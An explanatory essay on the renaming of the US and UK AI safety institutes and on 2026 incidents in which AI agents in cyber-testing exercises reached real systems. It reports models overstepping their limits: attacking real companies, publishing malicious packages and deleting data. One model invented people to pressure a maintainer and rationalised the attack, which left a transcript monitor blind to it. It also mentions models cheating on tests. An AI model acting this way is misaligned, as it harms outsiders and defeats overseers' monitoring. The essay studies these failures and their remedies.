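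The project behind DualChem, a chemistry test for AI models, continued through two changes to the American institute's name. Scale AI proposed working with the original institute, signed an agreement in February 2025 and published the test in October 2026. The test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

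Lutnick's emphasis on "demonstrable risks" seems to favour what Steinhardt calls the engineering approach, which starts from problems that researchers can already observe. The centre has still studied some concerns of AI safety researchers, such as AI agents cheating on tests to get higher scores, which is a form of the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016.

The centre's budget limits it more than its name does. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The bill would also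 rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Who gained authority

In Britain, security agencies gained influence but no new powers over AI models. The institute works with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, but DSIT had already promised in 2023 to draw on defence and intelligence expertise. The institute is still part of a civilian department, and companies still give it access to their models voluntarily.

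That dependence on companies worries some critics more than the loss of work on bias. Khlaaf, speaking for the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the dangers of using commercial AI in defence, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead officials to approve systems before they are ready. Khlaaf wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. The government gave critics a reason to worry when it announced the new name alongside an agreement to explore using Anthropic's models, which the institute also tests, in public services. However, the renaming did not create this problem, because the institute had relied on companies' cooperation since 2023.

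The American evidence for securitisation is stronger. An executive order of June 2026 gave the lead on the secure release of frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and required them only to consult NIST (Federal Register, 2026). In the early 1980s, too, the NSA rather than NIST (then the National Bureau of Standards) took on the evaluation of secure computers.

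The order lets the government examine a model for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees, Newsday reported. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had much stronger measures in mind. The centre's testing is also voluntary. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it has renegotiated earlier ones to fit Lutnick's instructions, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

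The American centre has also become less open. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing safety reports on particular AI systems. ABC News carried a claim by two anonymous former officials that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think a link to the president could bring the centre more money.

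Secrecy about security may explain the missing reports, but staffing problems could too. The centre has lost staff. One director left within days of being hired in April, the next resigned a few months later, and there has been no permanent director since. The centre still publishes general guidance, and NIST is asking for comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not.

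### Politics and the choice of names

The American body's third name had the most clearly political origin. President Trump said in July 2025 that the word "artificial" was unsuitable for AI, and in September 2026 he ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea through a poll on Trump's social network and a speech at the United Nations. The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The six tasks on its NIST page are almost identical to those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

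The timing of the British renaming suggests that foreign policy was the reason. Labour kept the old name for its first seven months in office, then changed it 25 days after Trump's inauguration. That same week, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come "to talk about AI safety". Meyer concluded that Britain was falling into line with Trump.

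Kyle's own explanation was that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. That is a good reason to test for weapons and cyberattacks, but it does not explain why he specifically ruled out work on freedom of speech, which DSIT had not listed among the institute's tests in 2023. Freedom of speech was a frequent concern of the Trump administration, as Lutnick's complaint about censorship shows. This evidence is circumstantial, and both explanations could be true.

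No comparable evidence suggests that computer security specialists, intelligence officers or members of any other profession asked for the new names. Professional background probably affected the research more than the names. The British institute employed people who had worked on alignment and on how AI influences its users, and they continued to study both after "safety" disappeared from the institute's name. It had no similar group committed to discrimination research, or at least none that kept the subject on the institute's agenda.

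## AI models that entered real systems during tests in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, which dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025, continued to test models for both cyberattacks and loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its tests did both when they tried to attack real people they had not been asked to attack. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar cases that summer. Some specialists blamed the test setup, while others blamed the models. Anthropic and the institute reran events with changed facts, which gives unusually direct evidence about the causes.

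### What happened

Anthropic and the British institute were running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve secret data called the "flag". Testers use these exercises to learn what a model could do for a criminal, so they switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, described three incidents, and the company added a fourth on 9 September. All four happened in exercises built by the contractor Irregular. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the connection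 was open by mistake.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it in less than an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. It copied user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.
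- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 test runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

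According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Meta disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access and that the model then exploited a weakness at another company. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of the British incident, cites an NBC News report that a Google model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

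### The security diagnosis

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called OpenAI's breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story". A week later, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar drew the same lesson from Anthropic's first disclosure. On this view, testers should have isolated the exercise and monitored what left it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) also put the responsibility on people, writing that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which treats the model as the institute's tool.

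Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and the British institute did so deliberately. In Martin's view, nobody was monitoring the agents in all of these cases.

Anthropic's first diagnosis was similar. In July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It said the models arguably had good reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise, because their instructions said they were offline. This explanation also suited Anthropic, since a faulty test damages its business less than a faulty model does. But the company accepted responsibility for the fixes rather than leaving them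 to Irregular.

### The alignment diagnosis

By September Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's written reasoning. It now identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm.

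The Mythos 5 case gave the strongest evidence. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic's researchers later showed fresh copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system, so the model could recognise the evidence when it was not trying to capture a flag.

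Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented much of the harm in that case. The research model seems to have stopped partly by luck, because it continued in most reruns.

Anthropic's response to the British incident changed in the same way. In August it said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about testing agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October it was criticizing the model for severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

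AI researchers were divided on the alignment diagnosis. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several companies suggested a problem that developers did not know how to remove. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, saw an old machine learning problem, reward hacking, but put more weight on human decisions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Hobbhahn also agreed with Martin that the institute should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

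### The British replay

Järviniemi and five colleagues at the institute tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary of its work. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, added up to 16 clarifications, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. They clarified, for example, that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real.

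The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 runs. The researchers also asked the model about the situation separately. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

This result is strong evidence that the test's configuration was not the only cause of the attacks. If the model attacked only because its instructions had misled it about its surroundings, accurate information should have made it attack less, but correcting the facts was not enough to do that, at least for Mythos 5.

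Adding an instruction to the summary worked much better. When the researchers included a section that said "do not attack", the model continued in only three of 25 runs. The institute's original prompts had not told agents to avoid social engineering, so the explanation that blames configuration still partly holds. However, three in 25 is 12%, and with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Testers may run an exercise thousands of times, so even 3% would be too high if the model could reach the internet.

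The replay began when the attack was already under way, so it doesn't show whether Mythos 5 would have attacked if it had known the facts from the beginning. The surroundings were also simulated, and a model that noticed this might have behaved differently. Järviniemi and colleagues think this had little effect on their main findings about Mythos 5, but it is why they left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replay.

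They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated exercises, to see whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, so they may have improved less than these figures suggest.

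### Why isolation was also necessary

None of these models could have reached an outsider without a network connection. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Britain's AISI (2026) agrees on the principle, writing that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

An open connection did not always lead to an attack. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, which may have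 pushed agents towards other routes. But agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

The best explanation for the British incident therefore includes both the open internet and the model's behaviour. Isolation would have been the more reliable way to protect outsiders during the tests, but it is a less complete remedy for ordinary use, because many customers want agents that can work on the real internet. OpenAI's case also shows that a capable model may escape an environment its developer thought was sealed.

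The two problems can also make each other worse. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Testing the model without its surrounding system, as research on adversarial examples usually does, would have missed this weakness.

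### Reporting duties and consent

The Record reported that the incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. A compliance officer would want to know who had to be told and by when. The comparison below illustrates that view but does not come from anything a compliance officer has published.

| | Happened | Discovered | Affected parties contacted | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
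| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| British incident | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |

Anthropic contacted the first three organisations within three days of finding the incidents, but some of the intrusions were months old by then. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. A compliance officer might therefore ask for regular reviews of test records as well as a reporting deadline.

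Neither Anthropic nor the institute cited a legal duty to report in its first account. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Its definition centres on deaths, injuries, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their own developers, so it may not have covered these cases. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but also sets a high threshold for harm.

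Data protection law can apply to less serious harm. In Britain, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If a company had not noticed an intrusion, the 72 hours would start only when the AI developer contacted it.

An ethicist might begin with the software maintainer, who never agreed to take part in an experiment. This reading is also hypothetical, though Martin's demand that people take responsibility for the agents they create comes close to it. The institute admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Outsiders provided some of the last safeguards. The maintainer had to refuse the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure environment.

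Hospital ethics committees review experiments on patients before they start. An ethicist could ask for a similar review of tests that might reach the public, and for compensation if something goes wrong. Isolating the tests would also protect outsiders, but it would not give them a say in which risks testers may take.

### What changed afterwards

The first changes followed from the security diagnosis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a pause in testing, stronger isolation for high-risk exercises and a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that include running exercises without internet access by default and checking this before each one. Testers should write "you should not access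 the internet" in prompts rather than "you do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access.

The British institute made similar changes. Its testers must now justify internet access, which used to be standard, and it is adding live monitoring. By early August it had also scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

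The alignment diagnosis led Anthropic to re-examine how it had trained Mythos 5. The company had made two versions, and it trained the first on some early exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when a task was impossible within the rules. For the second, it left these exercises out and also discouraged unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now calls removing those exercises a mistake.

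A later experiment supports that judgment. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version that had received more of this training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 for biased reasoning and the other version averaged 2.8. Anthropic has since expanded the training and added tests for the behaviour, but has not found a single root cause.

Anthropic's August and September accounts give no budget for either remedy, so neither diagnosis clearly received more money. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their goals by early summer. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April to fix tasks that rewarded cheating. Both efforts began before the incidents were disclosed in July, so neither was a response to the disclosures.

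Security gained more rules. Isolation is easier to require because testers can check a network connection before each exercise, whereas nobody yet knows how to certify that a model will respect its limits. Anthropic's response reflects this difference in that it made commitments for outside testers, but its training changes remain internal decisions. The incidents also gave lawmakers an argument for wider controls. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, said on 6 August that the British findings made it more urgent to pass the bill before the end of the year, Forkast reported.

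Biased reasoning partly fits the definition of a neglected risk. Anthropic had described milder forms of it in earlier reports on its models, but was not tracking it closely during training. The company spent heavily on the related problem of cheating in training, so it had not ignored alignment in general. The British institute made a comparable mistake about security. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and later admitted that it was too slow to revisit that judgment as models became more capable.
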